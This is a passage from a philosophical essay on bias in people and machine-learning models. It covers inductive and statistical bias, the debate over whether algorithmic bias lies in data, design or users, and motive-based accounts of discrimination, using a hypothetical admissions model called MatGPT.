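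Some algorithms can still be better than others in practice, because the theorem depends on giving every target function equal weight. The same assumption made it impossible to learn anything about the urn. It is also far from neutral, because nearly all of the functions it counts are patternless. With 20 yes/no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of 1,048,576. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them can be described in 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. Rules that a person could state in a sentence therefore count for practically nothing in the average.

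Micah Goldblum and colleagues replied in 2023 that real problems disproportionately produce data with short descriptions, and that neural networks are biased towards short descriptions too. They found this bias even in language models with random weights. They also found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields. One general bias towards simplicity may therefore work for many problems, without engineers having to tailor a new one to each.

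No one can prove from past data alone that the world will stay orderly. Antony traces this point to David Hume, who argued that people cannot learn from experience that the future will resemble the past, because they have to assume it before they can use experience as evidence of anything. The only available justification is the practical one that people who reason this way seem to do well, which is enough for building models and making everyday decisions.

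The theorem also gives MatGPT's defenders only limited help, because it implies that a model needs some bias but not which one. A university that marks women down therefore can't excuse itself by saying that every learner must be biased.

### How a bias can reduce error

Statistical bias can be useful as well, as with the cut tape measure that was more accurate than the careless nurse. The usual measure of an estimator's accuracy is its mean squared error, the average squared distance between its estimates and the true value. It has two parts:

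mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance here is the average squared difference between the estimates and their own average. To derive the formula, we can write each error as the sum of two differences, the estimate minus the average estimate and the average estimate minus the truth. Squaring this sum gives both squares plus twice the product of the differences. The second difference is constant and the first averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero and only the squares remain.

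Suppose the true value is 1 and an instrument gives a single reading with no bias and a variance of 1. If a researcher uses the reading as it stands, the expected squared error is 0 + 1 = 1. If she halves it, her estimates average 0.5, so the bias is −0.5 and its square is 0.25. Halving also divides the variance by four, which makes it 0.25. The expected squared error is now 0.5, half of what it was, although she has deliberately made her estimates too low on average. (Halving is in fact the best possible multiplier here, but anyone who knew that would already know the true value and wouldn't need the instrument.)

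Halving the reading reduces the total error only if the true value is within about 1.73 (the square root of 3) of zero. If it were 3, the halved reading would have a squared bias of 2.25 and a total error of 2.5, and she would have done better to leave the reading alone. So halving amounts to betting, before seeing the reading, that the true value is small, and here the statistical bias comes from an inductive one. Inductive bias doesn't always produce statistical bias, though. A program that considers only straight lines has a strong inductive bias, but its estimates need not have any statistical bias if the true relation is a straight line.

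The amount of data also matters. If the researcher averages several readings before halving, the variance falls but the bias stays at −0.5. Halving helps with one or two readings, makes no difference with three, and does harm with four or more. Psychologists face the same trade-off when they estimate how test scores are distributed at each age. According to *Bias-Variance Trade-Off in Continuous Test Norming* (2020), a flexible model that fits the population generally has a smaller bias than a restricted one that does not, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample.

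Gigerenzer's defence of mental shortcuts, or heuristics, rests partly on this arithmetic. He studied one called "take the best", which can be used to guess which of two cities is larger. It checks clues one at a time, starting with the most useful, such as whether a city is the capital or has a major airport, and decides on the first clue that separates the two. Because it ignores the remaining clues, it goes wrong when several weaker ones together outweigh a stronger one. But it has very little to estimate from data, so chance patterns in a small sample don't affect it much. In the 1990s Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared it with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together. Regression fitted the known cases better, but "take the best" was slightly better at predicting new ones.

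Kahneman and Tversky mostly compared people's judgements with the rules of logic and probability, but someone can break those rules and still predict well. *Adaptive Biases in the Wild*, which introduces a journal's special issue, similarly complains that the dominant tradition in research on bias has concentrated on such violations, although biases can also be functional. Johnson places her own account nearer to Gigerenzer's and Kelly's nearer to Kahneman and Tversky's. Gigerenzer's argument is strongest where data are scarce and the shortcut suits the surroundings, so it applies less to a university with 50,000 student records than to someone guessing about two cities.

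Reducing the average error can also be unfair to someone. Suppose the true value of 1 is how much students from a small town outperform the average, and the university has only one noisy reading of it because it has admitted so few of them. Halving the reading halves the expected error, but it also means the university will, on average, credit these students with half their real advantage. A student from the town could reasonably object to this, even if an engineer defended it as more accurate.

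### Bias as a response to inconclusive evidence

Philosophers call the gap between evidence and conclusion underdetermination. In *Bias: Friend or Foe?*, a chapter in Brownstein and Saul's collection on implicit bias, Antony called it the largest problem that any finite knower faces. In her later lecture she credits W. V. O. Quine with changing the question to how people know as much as they do about the world from so little evidence. He answered that they bring biases with them, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. Noam Chomsky argued similarly that children must start with some constraints on what a grammar can be, because they master one by the age of four without formal instruction, although what they hear is compatible with many other grammars.

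Antony contrasts this with what she calls "Dragnet Objectivity", after the television detective who wanted only the facts. Under this ideal, an objective person believes what the evidence supports and adds nothing. She argues that anyone who achieved this would know less than the rest of us.

Johnson defines biases generally as assumptions that are not themselves evidence and that systematically narrow the possible conclusions to a manageable number. Her main example comes from vision. The eye receives a flat image, which countless arrangements of solid objects could have produced. When a page shows two shaded discs, one bright at the top and dark at the bottom and the other the reverse, most people see the first as a bump and the second as a dent, though both are flat. The visual system works on the assumption that light comes from above, which would make a bump bright at the top and a dent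 bright at the bottom. Johnson suggests that the eyes of deep-sea creatures, whose light might come from cracks in the Earth's mantle, would work on the opposite assumption, so these creatures would see the first disc as a dent.

People don't discover this assumption by introspection, and they have no stake in where the light comes from. The assumption is right nearly everywhere and fails mainly with pictures drawn to exploit it. Johnson takes these features to be typical of biases. A bias can operate without the person knowing it, and how well it works depends on the surroundings.

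The functional account defines a bias by what it does, so very different things can be the same bias, just as a clock can run on a pendulum or a quartz crystal. Mr T's belief, Ms O's automatic association and MatGPT's code all lead from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, though that fact does not establish whether she is suitable. A sexist programmer could have produced the same result with a line of code that deducts points from women.

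MatGPT's version is the hardest to notice because its code contains no statement about women. Johnson compares it to a chess player who always tries to get her queen out early without ever having thought of doing so. She is aware of every move she makes, but is surprised when her opponent complains about the pattern.

Johnson (2024), in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, adds that a social bias must take membership of a social group as its input and attribute a stereotypical feature as its output. Her example is the assumption that men are dangerous. In perception, this bias may be only a statistical link between being male and being dangerous, perhaps learned from years of watching films. In thought, it may rest on essentialism, the assumption that members of a group share a hidden nature that explains how they behave. Johnson cites a study by Taylor and colleagues (2009) in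 which children aged 5 to 10 heard about a baby boy raised on an island with only women and girls, or a baby girl raised among only men and boys. The children still tended to predict the baby's later interests from its sex, although they did so less often than for its physical features.

The difference matters for getting rid of the bias. Johnson proposes that argument may weaken a belief in hidden natures, while a perceptual link may respond better to repeated examples of harmless men. One person can have both, so removing one may leave the other intact. She thinks this helps explain why social biases are so persistent.

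### Whether the word still says anything

Johnson's slogan is that "bias exists anywhere induction does". If so, every model that makes predictions about new cases is biased, even the fairest possible one, and calling MatGPT biased would not distinguish it from any other such model. But *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* observes that in policy and activism the charge carries moral demands, for example to correct the algorithm or to compensate its victims. Using induction is not enough by itself to make anyone owe compensation.

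Antony describes an older version of the difficulty, which she calls the "Bias Paradox". Feminist critics had argued that no one can achieve the impartial view that male philosophers claimed for themselves, but if they are right, it is unclear what is wrong with male bias. Antony answers that good and bad biases can come from the same mental habits and that the difference lies in the environment. Generalising from what one sees works well enough with tigers, but in a society that has kept women out of mathematics, people who do it will notice regularities that injustice has produced, and they will be misled if they take these to show what women are capable of.

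Johnson accepts that it matters whether a bias tends to lead to the truth, but adds that it also matters how it does so. Suppose two people think that an unknown man is more likely to be violent than an unknown woman, one because of crime statistics and the other because of a belief in a violent male essence. They make the same prediction, so a test of predictions alone could not distinguish their biases. By Johnson's criteria, however, the first bias is warranted only if the statistical regularity holds, and the second only if men really have such an essence.

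She answers the charge of triviality by saying that calling something a bias only begins an inquiry into which bias it is, where it came from, how it works and what it does to people. Her conditions for a social bias also exclude some systems, such as a program that forecasts rain, which has only an inductive bias.

The word "accent" works similarly. Linguists hold that everyone has an accent, and they have learned a lot by studying accents in this general sense. In ordinary conversation, though, "she has an accent" means that she doesn't sound like the people around her. Both uses are correct, but if a man couldn't get a job because of his accent, it would be a bad argument to tell him that the interviewers had accents too. A university that answers Mary by citing Mitchell makes the same argument.

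The general claim that every learner needs a bias is still informative, because many people deny it. Companies sometimes defend a model by saying that it has no opinions and only follows the data. The eight rules show that no model only follows the data, since the same data permitted opposite predictions about Mary. The functional account establishes this, but it doesn't yet show that anything is wrong with the model.

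It is less clear that all these biases form a single kind. Yudkowsky, replying to a reader of his post, wrote that cognitive biases are not like inductive ones despite the shared name. Khalidi and Mugg, whose work Johnson discusses, doubt that biases form a kind in psychology, because they expect members of a kind to have a common cause, and a belief and an association may have different causes. Johnson replies that not all explanations are causal and that a shared role can be enough to make biases a kind. Berker, who is suspicious of any non-pejorative sense of the word, might say that Johnson has a good theory of something other than bias. This objection is mostly about the label. Johnson, like Kelly, offers a more precise replacement for the everyday concept, so the test is whether the replacement explains anything. It explains MatGPT better than it explains some familiar human cases.

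### The exchange between Johnson and Kelly

In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson tried to unify her account with Kelly's norm-theoretic one, on which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. She argued that his symmetry cases are also cases of underdetermination. The features of two identical bales of hay do not settle which one the donkey should eat, but a habit of going left does. This stretches the idea of underdetermination, because the donkey has all the evidence it needs about the hay and lacks only a reason to choose one bale over the other.

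Johnson also sees a difficulty for Kelly in the visual system's assumption that light comes from above. Vision scientists call this assumption a bias, but it doesn't seem to violate any genuine norm, and it helps people see. Kelly can class it as a bias in the neutral sense, like that of a coin. Johnson thinks he would then need to explain what good and bad biases have in common, just as she needs to explain why some biases are bad.

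*Bias, Norm, and Function* (2025), Johnson's comments on Kelly's book, raises several concerns about his account. Kelly's reply, *In defense of bias*, defends the account and counters that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination.

Johnson had discussed this worry in a note to *Varieties of Bias*, crediting Kelly with raising it. Her examples are status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An employee shows status quo bias, for instance, if she keeps an old pension plan after reading a comparison that shows a new one is better in every respect. Johnson suggests that a defender of the functional account could appeal to what the bias is for. A habit of sticking with the familiar may have evolved to deal with real uncertainty, and it would keep that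 function even when nothing is uncertain, just as a heart that beats badly still has the function of pumping blood. Johnson concedes that it is hard to say which problems many of these biases evolved to solve.

That reply is reasonable, but it makes the account difficult to test, because one can nearly always imagine some past uncertainty that a habit might have helped with. It also does little to explain a simpler case, in which a referee sees a home player commit an obvious foul, knows the rule, and lets play continue. He has drawn no conclusion from inconclusive evidence, yet he is about as biased as a referee can be. A theory of bias ought to include him without appealing to evolution, so Kelly has the stronger argument on this point.

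Johnson's account fits learned models much better than it fits the referee. MatGPT's job is to turn an inconclusive file into a score, and no one has to guess at its evolutionary history, because its developers trained it for that purpose. The two accounts differ on other software. A program that deletes every application from a woman makes no inference about anyone's ability. Kelly can readily call it biased, while Johnson would have to find an inference somewhere, perhaps in the mind of whoever wrote it. A model that predicted every applicant's career correctly and treated all of them fairly would still be biased on Johnson's account, since it reached its predictions from files that left the outcome open, but on Kelly's it would not be biased against any of them.

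## The view that the bias lies in the data or the people and not in the model

A university could admit that MatGPT's scores are unfair to Mary and still deny that MatGPT is biased. Its lawyers might argue that the program is only mathematics, or that it just summarises the records it received, so that any bias belongs to the records or to whoever made them. Or they might withdraw the admission and argue that the scores are accurate, and that an accurate score can't be biased. These arguments are separate, and one can succeed where another fails.

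### Whether mathematics can be biased

The shortest defence of this view is that algorithms cannot be biased because they are mathematical abstractions, and mathematical abstractions cannot be biased. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) sets out this argument and quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that machine-learning algorithms "know nothing about race, gender or socioeconomic status" and can no more be racist or sexist than the formula y = ax + b. On this view, calling an algorithm sexist is a category mistake, like calling the number seven jealous. Stinson agrees as far as pure logic goes, since "exclusive OR", the operation that gives "true" when exactly one of two statements is true, is not elitist.

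Domingos's formula, y = ax + b, does little to support his case. Before a and b have values, it covers every straight line and favors no group. Training replaces a and b with numbers. Suppose x is 1 for women and 0 for men, y is the score, and the fitted formula is y = −0.14x + 0.55. This is still mathematics, but it gives every man 0.55 and every woman 0.41. Domingos is right about the general formula, and more or less right about the procedure that finds the numbers, but the university scores Mary with the fitted formula.

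A model is an equation together with what its variables stand for. Someone could insist that y = −0.14x + 0.55 is just an equation, which might equally describe the temperature of a fridge, but that is true only of the equation without its interpretation. Similarly, a sentence is just a row of letters until it belongs to a language, but sentences can still be false.

Bridewell and colleagues have a different objection. Many AI researchers also believe that the human mind is an algorithm. If people are algorithms and algorithms cannot be biased, then people cannot be biased, which is absurd. Researchers could deny that people are algorithms, but that is awkward for anyone who hopes to write a program with all of a person's abilities. Bridewell and colleagues suggest narrowing the premises. People start out as general learning algorithms, and such algorithms have no social bias before they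 are trained on data, so people have no social bias before they have any experience. This might be true. Preschool children already show measurable biases about race and gender, but it is unclear how much of this they have learned. The narrower argument doesn't show that MatGPT is unbiased, because MatGPT has already been trained and is therefore comparable to an adult rather than a newborn.

### The blurred photograph of Barack Obama

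A more popular defence is that trained models can behave badly, but the fault lies in their data. People quarrelled publicly about this defence in June 2020, over a program called PULSE. PULSE takes a small, blurred photograph of a face and produces a sharp face that would look like the original if shrunk. A user gave it a blurred but easily recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man. According to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, it also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair.

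Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that PULSE was trained on photographs mostly of white people, and that the exact same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." According to The Gradient, which collected the exchange, LeCun then denied doing so and listed five causes of social bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the training objective, and how people deploy the model. He argued that engineers used to introduce a lot of bias by designing features by hand, but that modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, which leaves the data as the main source of bias.

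This claim is much better than the slogan, and there is evidence for it. PULSE's creators also blamed the imbalance in their data. *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a newsletter article on the affair, reports that when they trained the system on more diverse faces, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 per cent.

But the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces without changing the data. Many sharp faces match the same blurred one, so PULSE searches for a match among the faces that an image generator, StyleGAN, can draw. In a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database, Klingemann describes using the same StyleGAN model and the same blurred Obama but starting the search from different random places. Several of the resulting faces were not white. StyleGAN had therefore learned to draw such faces from its mostly white photographs, but PULSE's search tended to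 miss them. The faces change whether one varies only the data, as in LeCun's Senegal example, or only the search, as Klingemann did, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two was *the* source of the bias.

Another critic, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, pointed to the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. He predicted that even with photographs of the whole American population, a squared-error loss would make almost everyone look white, while an absolute-error loss might make more people look black. The loss does matter, but in the simplest case its effect is the reverse. Suppose nine people in ten have a skin brightness of 80, the tenth has 20, and a model must give one number for everybody. The squared error is smallest at the mean, which is 74. The absolute error is smallest at the median, which is 80, the same as if the tenth person were left out. Real image models are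 far more complicated, so El Mhamdi may have been right about them. In either case, the loss is the engineers' choice and not a property of the photographs.

### An unbiased model from biased data

LeCun's slogan is also wrong because biased data don't always produce a biased model. In a blog post on algorithmic discrimination, Stucchio (2016) argues that regression, the simplest kind of machine learning, can detect a bias in its inputs and correct it.

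Suppose a college's entrance test takes 10 points off every applicant from the north of the country, perhaps because its questions use southern vocabulary. A northerner and a southerner who both have an ability of 70 will score 60 and 70. The college later measures everyone's performance fairly, and to keep the arithmetic simple, performance equals ability. A model that has both the test score and the region will then learn

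performance = score + 10 × north

where "north" is 1 for northerners and 0 for everyone else. Nobody told the program that the test was unfair. It adds the 10 points back because that gives the closest match to the later performance.

Stucchio simulated a messier version with 1,000 students and two noisy tests, both of which marked black students down by half a point. The regression gave each test a weight of about a third, so the two markdowns together would have lowered a black student's predicted score by about 0.33. But it also added 0.32 for being black, which almost exactly cancelled the loss. This adjustment became negative when he reversed the bias in the tests, and was close to zero when he made the tests fair. Stucchio concludes that critics who expect algorithms to share human prejudices are anthropomorphising them, since a program that minimises error will use race only if race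 helps it predict.

To make the correction, the model has to be able to tell the groups apart. When Stucchio deleted the race column, the correction disappeared. In the college example, suppose a quarter of the applicants who score 60 are northerners. Their true level is 70 and everyone else's is 60, so the best single prediction is 62.5, which is 7.5 too low for the northerners and 2.5 too high for the rest. The college may have deleted the column precisely to prevent discrimination. (If other columns hint at the group, a model can recover part of the correction through them, as it did in another of Stucchio's simulations.)

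The correction also depends on a fair measure of performance. Suppose the college uses supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors take 10 points off northerners too. The northerner with an ability of 70 now has a score of 60 and a rating of 60, while the equally able southerner has 70 and 70. The score predicts the rating perfectly, so the model adds nothing for northerners. If the supervisors take off 15 points, the best fit *subtracts* 5. The rule is

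adjustment = points the test takes off − points the ratings take off

Only the difference between the two markdowns affects the model, so nobody can work out either markdown from the adjustment alone. An adjustment of zero could mean that both measures are fair or that both are equally unfair. Checking the model on new cases won't reveal the markdowns either, because its predictions match the ratings exactly.

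Stucchio sees part of this difficulty. He shows that a regression gives the same answer whether the tests are biased against a group or the group really does better than its test scores suggest. But he assumes throughout that the outcome is fairly measured. He cites research on American colleges. By his method, entrance tests and similar measures come out as mildly biased against women and Asian students and fairly strongly biased in favour of black students. That follows only if college grades are fair and students' circumstances at college don't differ in other ways that affect their grades.

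He also responds to the worry that some groups have too few examples, arguing that errors from small samples have no preferred direction, so there is no reason to expect them to copy human prejudice. This is true of chance errors, but a supervisor who marks a group down errs in the same direction every time, and more data will only help the model learn that error more exactly.

Stucchio wrote to defend algorithms, but his simulations are a problem for the view that a model simply passes on the bias it receives. The same unfair test led to a fair model with the group column and an unfair one without it. One could reply that the choice of columns is also part of "the data", but then the term covers much of what engineers do when they design a model.

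### Bias that comes from the design

A model can be biased even when nothing is wrong with its data. Stinson's example is k-means, a standard method for sorting points into groups. The user chooses the number of centres, and the method places them to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre.

Suppose a bus company uses k-means to place two stops along a straight road, minimising the sum of squared distances between people and their nearest stop. A hundred people live at kilometre 0, another hundred at kilometre 10, and five at kilometre 30. If the stops are at kilometres 5 and 30, two hundred people live 5 km from a stop and the sum is 200 × 25 = 5,000. If the stops are at kilometres 0 and about 11, the sum is about 1,905, so this arrangement is better by the k-means criterion, but the five people at the end of the road are about 19 km from the nearest stop.

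The company's data are complete and correct, and the method worked exactly as designed. If the company instead treated the two hundred and the five as separate groups and minimised the average squared distance for whichever group was worse off, the stops would be at 5 and 30. Stinson cites Ghadiri and colleagues (2021), who changed the objective of k-means to make it fairer to smaller groups like the five.

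LeCun's preferred remedy, making the categories equally frequent in training, would also work here. If the company counted each of the five people forty times, k-means would give them their own stop, but the data would no longer match the real road. One reply to LeCun pointed out that the decision to rebalance is also an algorithmic choice.

K-means also weakens the claim that a procedure is unbiased until it is applied to data. It contains nothing about northerners or women, so it has no bias against any particular group. But whatever the points represent, it tends to favour a large group over a small one that lies far from it. Stinson makes a similar complaint about the common practice of training models for the highest average accuracy, which favours whatever works for the majority. So the argument from mathematics holds for learning algorithms, but only for bias against particular, named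 groups.

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) describes the idea that models merely reflect the bias in their datasets as a "surprisingly sticky belief". One of her examples is differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any one person's record can affect a model, usually by adding random noise. A university with 5,000 records from city schools can add noise and still learn what city students are like, but if it has only twelve records from a fishing village, the noise may hide whatever they have in common. The length of training matters too. Models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can reduce accuracy most for small groups. Hooker notes that engineers choose both the privacy technique and the length of training, and that both can change a model's accuracy for groups with few examples in the data. Stinson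 quotes her remark that her colleagues would find the point familiar if one called it "test-set accuracy" instead of "algorithmic bias".

Some models even exaggerate the patterns in their data. Suppose 70 per cent of the successful mathematicians in a set of records are men, and a program must guess each one's sex from a file that contains no useful clue. Guessing "man" at random 70 per cent of the time would reproduce the proportion in the records but be right in only 58 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while guessing "man" every time would be right in 70 per cent. Training for accuracy therefore turns a 70 per cent majority in the records into a 100 per cent majority in the guesses. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote in reply to LeCun that researchers had shown many times that a system can enlarge a small bias in its data. Stinson cites two studies from 2018 that found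 recommendation systems to be more biased than their training data.

A defender of the data view can correctly answer that there would have been nothing to exaggerate if the records had been evenly split. In this example, the direction of the bias comes from the records and its size comes from the choice of objective.

Recommendation systems make it difficult to separate bias in the data from bias in the model. Many of them recommend to each user what similar users liked. A new film has no ratings, so the system doesn't recommend it, few people watch it, and it gets hardly any ratings, while popular films collect more. An engineer who inspects the ratings a year later will find that they are biased and might well blame them for the system's poor recommendations, although the system helped to produce that bias.

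### Where a bias is and who is responsible for it

Stinson thinks the dispute confuses the question of where in a system the bias occurs with the question of who, if anyone, is to blame for it. "It's in the data" and "it's the programmers' fault" aren't competing claims, because they answer different questions. Finding the bias in the data doesn't show that the people who collected them were careless, and a model can be biased even if its developers had good intentions.

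*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, addresses both whether a system is biased and where the bias comes from. The paper counts a system as biased in the moral sense if the system unfairly discriminates, meaning that it denies someone a good or assigns them a bad outcome on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds, even if nobody intends this. It then sorts bias by origin. *Preexisting* bias was already there in society or in the designers. *Technical* bias comes from things like a small screen that hides some of the options. *Emergent* bias appears in use, for instance when a system gives written instructions to people who can't read.

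Stinson finds these categories too coarse for a case like Street Bump, an app that detected potholes through drivers' smartphones and reported them to the city. It missed many potholes in poor areas, where fewer people had smartphones. One could call this preexisting bias because of the inequality, technical bias because of the phones, or emergent bias because the designers misjudged who would use the app. Stinson instead asks at which stage the bias occurred: choosing the problem, collecting the data, designing the algorithm, building the model or using it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), by Suresh and Guttag, divides the process more finely and identifies seven sources of harm.

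The Toronto school boards, which assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically and then ran short of teachers, are a hard case for the data view. The list of surnames contained no errors to correct. But surnames are not evenly distributed across groups. In the 2000 American census, 6.8 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people. The bias came from the way the boards used alphabetical order, which is harmless where nobody has to wait. It is less clear that anyone was negligent, because that would require that the boards should have foreseen the problem.

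In the British case that gave Stinson's paper its title, the bias was in the model. The authorities cancelled the 2020 A-level exams, which decide university places in much of the UK, because of Covid-19. Teachers' grades are usually a little high, so an algorithm adjusted them to match the results of earlier years. Grades at private schools went up on average, while those at state schools in poor areas went down. Some students fell from an A*, the top grade, to a C and lost their university places.

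The training data included every school's past results, and Stinson argues that exam results are, if anything, less biased than teachers' grades. It was also reasonable to adjust for teachers who graded generously. The problem was that the model limited each student's grade according to the school's past results. If no one from a school had ever earned an A*, no one there could earn one in 2020. If 5 per cent of its students had failed in past years, the student ranked last out of twenty would fail, however good her work was.

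*Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) defines a model as more biased the less a new input moves it from its prior disposition, and as infinitely biased if inputs make no difference at all. The paper is about chatbots, but its definition fits this case well. A brilliant student at a school without an A* had no chance of one before the model processed her record, and the record didn't change that. Officials chose these constraints and were responsible for the bias, but it was in the formula, because a different formula could have given her the A* from the same records.

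The data view also tends to confuse where a bias came from with where it is now. If Mr T got his opinion of women from his father, we might blame him less, but we would still say that he was biased. Likewise, a model that learned from supervisors to mark down northerners is itself biased. In *Too old, too foreign, too replaceable*, an interview study of ageing immigrants at work, a compliance officer accepts that AI did not create the bias they met, but says it gave the old bias "a new, modern-looking reason".

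### Accurate models and misleading evidence

The defence that the model is accurate is harder to answer. If women in the records really did go on to careers in mathematics less often than men with similar files, a model that gives women lower scores has learned a real pattern. A doctor isn't biased against old people for knowing that heart attacks are more common in old age.

Russell's review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests an even stronger version, which also excuses false conclusions. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were wrong, but their evidence pointed that way, and it would be odd to call them biased. Russell holds that the norm for belief is to fit the evidence, and that truth is only the aim of following this norm. Someone with misleading evidence can therefore follow the norm perfectly and still believe falsehoods. By the same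 reasoning, if MatGPT fits its scores to misleading records, the resulting errors are bad luck and don't make it biased.

Kelly rejects the general principle behind this view. In the abstract of his talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, he maintains that people can be biased because of their social environment even if their internal cognitive processes are "functioning impeccably", a position he calls externalism about bias. *Political Epistemology, Rationality, and Externalism about Bias* (Kelly 2025) defends the thesis that a person's biases do not depend only on internal states and the causal relations among them. On this thesis, two people could be exactly alike internally even though only one of them is biased.

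Suppose Anna and Beth live in different countries and read newspapers that happen to be identical. Both conclude that immigrants commit most burglaries. Anna's newspaper covers every burglary, and she is right. Beth's covers a burglary only when an immigrant is responsible, and she has no way of knowing this. Beth has reasoned just as well as Anna, but an externalist can say that Beth is biased against immigrants and Anna is not. Kelly adds that rationality can require a person to be biased, even in the pejorative sense. Beth could avoid her bias only by ignoring her evidence.

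Srinivasan's *Radical Externalism* supports part of this answer. It argues that in cases of "bad ideology", justification more plausibly depends on how a belief is related to the world than on how things seem to the believer. The argument is about justification, so someone could accept it and still agree with Russell about bias. But it weakens Russell's assumption that fitting the evidence is all we can ask of a believer.

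I would expect many readers to side with Russell about Beth, because it seems harsh to criticise someone who has done everything right.

That reluctance doesn't extend to models, since no one worries about being unfair to MatGPT. A thermometer above a radiator can work perfectly and still give readings that are too high for the room. Externalism is therefore easier to accept for a model than for a person, and Russell's argument, whatever its merits for people, does little to show that MatGPT is unbiased.

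Johnson's fourth evaluator, Dr R, is an intermediate case. He rejects Mary solely because of her standardised test scores and deliberately avoids information about her sex. Johnson argues that Dr R's method could still be biased against women, if unequal access to test preparation explains both their lower scores and his habit of rejecting them. On Russell's view, Dr R has simply followed the evidence.

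A model can also match its records accurately and still be wrong about the world. Varoquaux, in *When AIs must overcome the data*, describes a medical AI trained early in an epidemic, using only completed hospital stays. Patients with mild cases had already gone home, while the seriously ill were still in hospital. Even if every record was correct, the disease would look milder than it was. The usual correction is to give more weight to the few records of people who have been ill for a long time. Varoquaux treats bias as a gap between the available data and the behaviour people want from the model, so accurate records don't rule it out.

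The defence is strongest when a model makes accurate predictions about the people it scores. Even then, it matters what the score is supposed to measure. If mathematics departments drive women out, a score of 0.41 could correctly forecast Mary's chances of a career but be far too low as a measure of her talent. *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* counts models that mirror social inequality as a source of algorithmic bias, even if their data are representative and correctly labelled. Someone who cares only about the forecast can reasonably disagree. Accuracy therefore defends some models, but only against the claim that their predictions are wrong.

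### When the people really are the problem

Sometimes the bias does lie with the people who use a model. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is (… and what it is not)* (2021) reports an example from Kentucky, where judges receive recommendations from a program that predicts defendants' behaviour. The judges overrode recommendations to grant bail more often for black defendants than for white ones. Even if the program's predictions had been perfect, the deployed system could have treated black defendants worse. (Whether such risk scores are themselves biased is a separate dispute.)

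One way to locate a bias is to change one part of a system and keep the rest the same. If the Kentucky courts had followed every recommendation, the gap due to the overrides would have disappeared without any change to the model. Retraining the model on better data would not have removed that gap, because the judges could have kept overriding the new recommendations in the same way.

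## The view that bias in the full sense needs a motive

On the most restrictive view of bias, someone is biased only if something they want or care about has distorted their judgement. MatGPT wants nothing, so it could be biased only by analogy, as a bent coin is, or through the people who made it.

A comparison of two football referees shows why the view is attractive. Both call more fouls against the visitors than against the home side, the first because he has bet on the home side, and the second because he has poor eyesight and sees the visitors' red shirts more clearly against the grass than the home side's green ones. Many people would call only the first referee biased. A defender of the motive view can admit that both referees harmed the visitors equally. But the first also let a bet decide a question that should depend only on what the players did.

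### Discrimination as an act of mind

The most developed defence of a view like this is about racism. J. L. A. Garcia (2018), in *Wrongful Racial Discrimination in Moral Analysis*, argues that discrimination is primarily a mental act in which someone notices a difference between people, or thinks they do, and treats it as important. Racial discrimination is wrong when it comes from disregard for people of that race. Only a person, or a group acting together, can discriminate in this sense. Rules, institutions and systems discriminate only derivatively, because people discriminate by setting them up, following them or keeping them in place.

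Garcia distinguishes causes from reasons. Striking a match causes it to light, but the strike isn't the match's reason for lighting. Similarly, someone's race can help cause a bad outcome without being anyone's reason for bringing it about. By this test, Mary's sex may help to cause her score of 0.41, but it isn't MatGPT's reason for rejecting her, as it is Mr T's, because MatGPT has no reasons.

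Disregard covers much more than hatred. Garcia's list includes complete indifference, concern that is too slight, concern that never leads to action, and condescension. He also allows that people can discriminate without being aware of it. Any of these attitudes can infect an institution when people design it, run it or fail to repair it. He gives the example of a subway fare increase that hurts black residents most, because more of them are poor and depend on the trains. Garcia considers the increase racist if the voters or their representatives can see this effect and, because they care too little about black people, refuse to do anything about it. He does not consider it racist because of the effect alone.

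Suppose two universities buy identical copies of MatGPT, and both learn from an audit that its scores for women are too low. The first has the program repaired, but the managers of the second leave it alone because only women are harmed. If we extend Garcia's account from race to sex, the second university now discriminates against women and the first never did, although before the audit Mary would have got the same 0.41 from either. Garcia accepts this sort of result. He writes that he "cheerfully" embraces the conclusion that indirect racial discrimination does not exist. Lawyers and philosophers use that term for cases where a neutral rule harms one racial group more than others, even if nobody intended it.

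The account explains well what is wrong with the second university, but it is less helpful to the auditors, who found the same thing in both copies before anyone had reacted to it. On this account, they would have to call it an error or a harm, and they could not tell from the weights whether it was also discrimination.

Nomy Arpaly's account of prejudice is about belief rather than action. She imagines Solomon, a boy in an isolated farming community who believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking. Everyone he trusts says so, and no woman he has met has shown any talent for it. Arpaly regards this as an honest mistake. Solomon then wins a place at a university, where he regularly meets women who are very good at abstract thinking. If he doesn't change his mind, Arpaly considers him prejudiced. Arpaly and Schroeder later explained this kind of irrationality by a lack of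 good will. Basu's *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* summarises their view as the claim that prejudiced people are ready to believe anything bad about a group.

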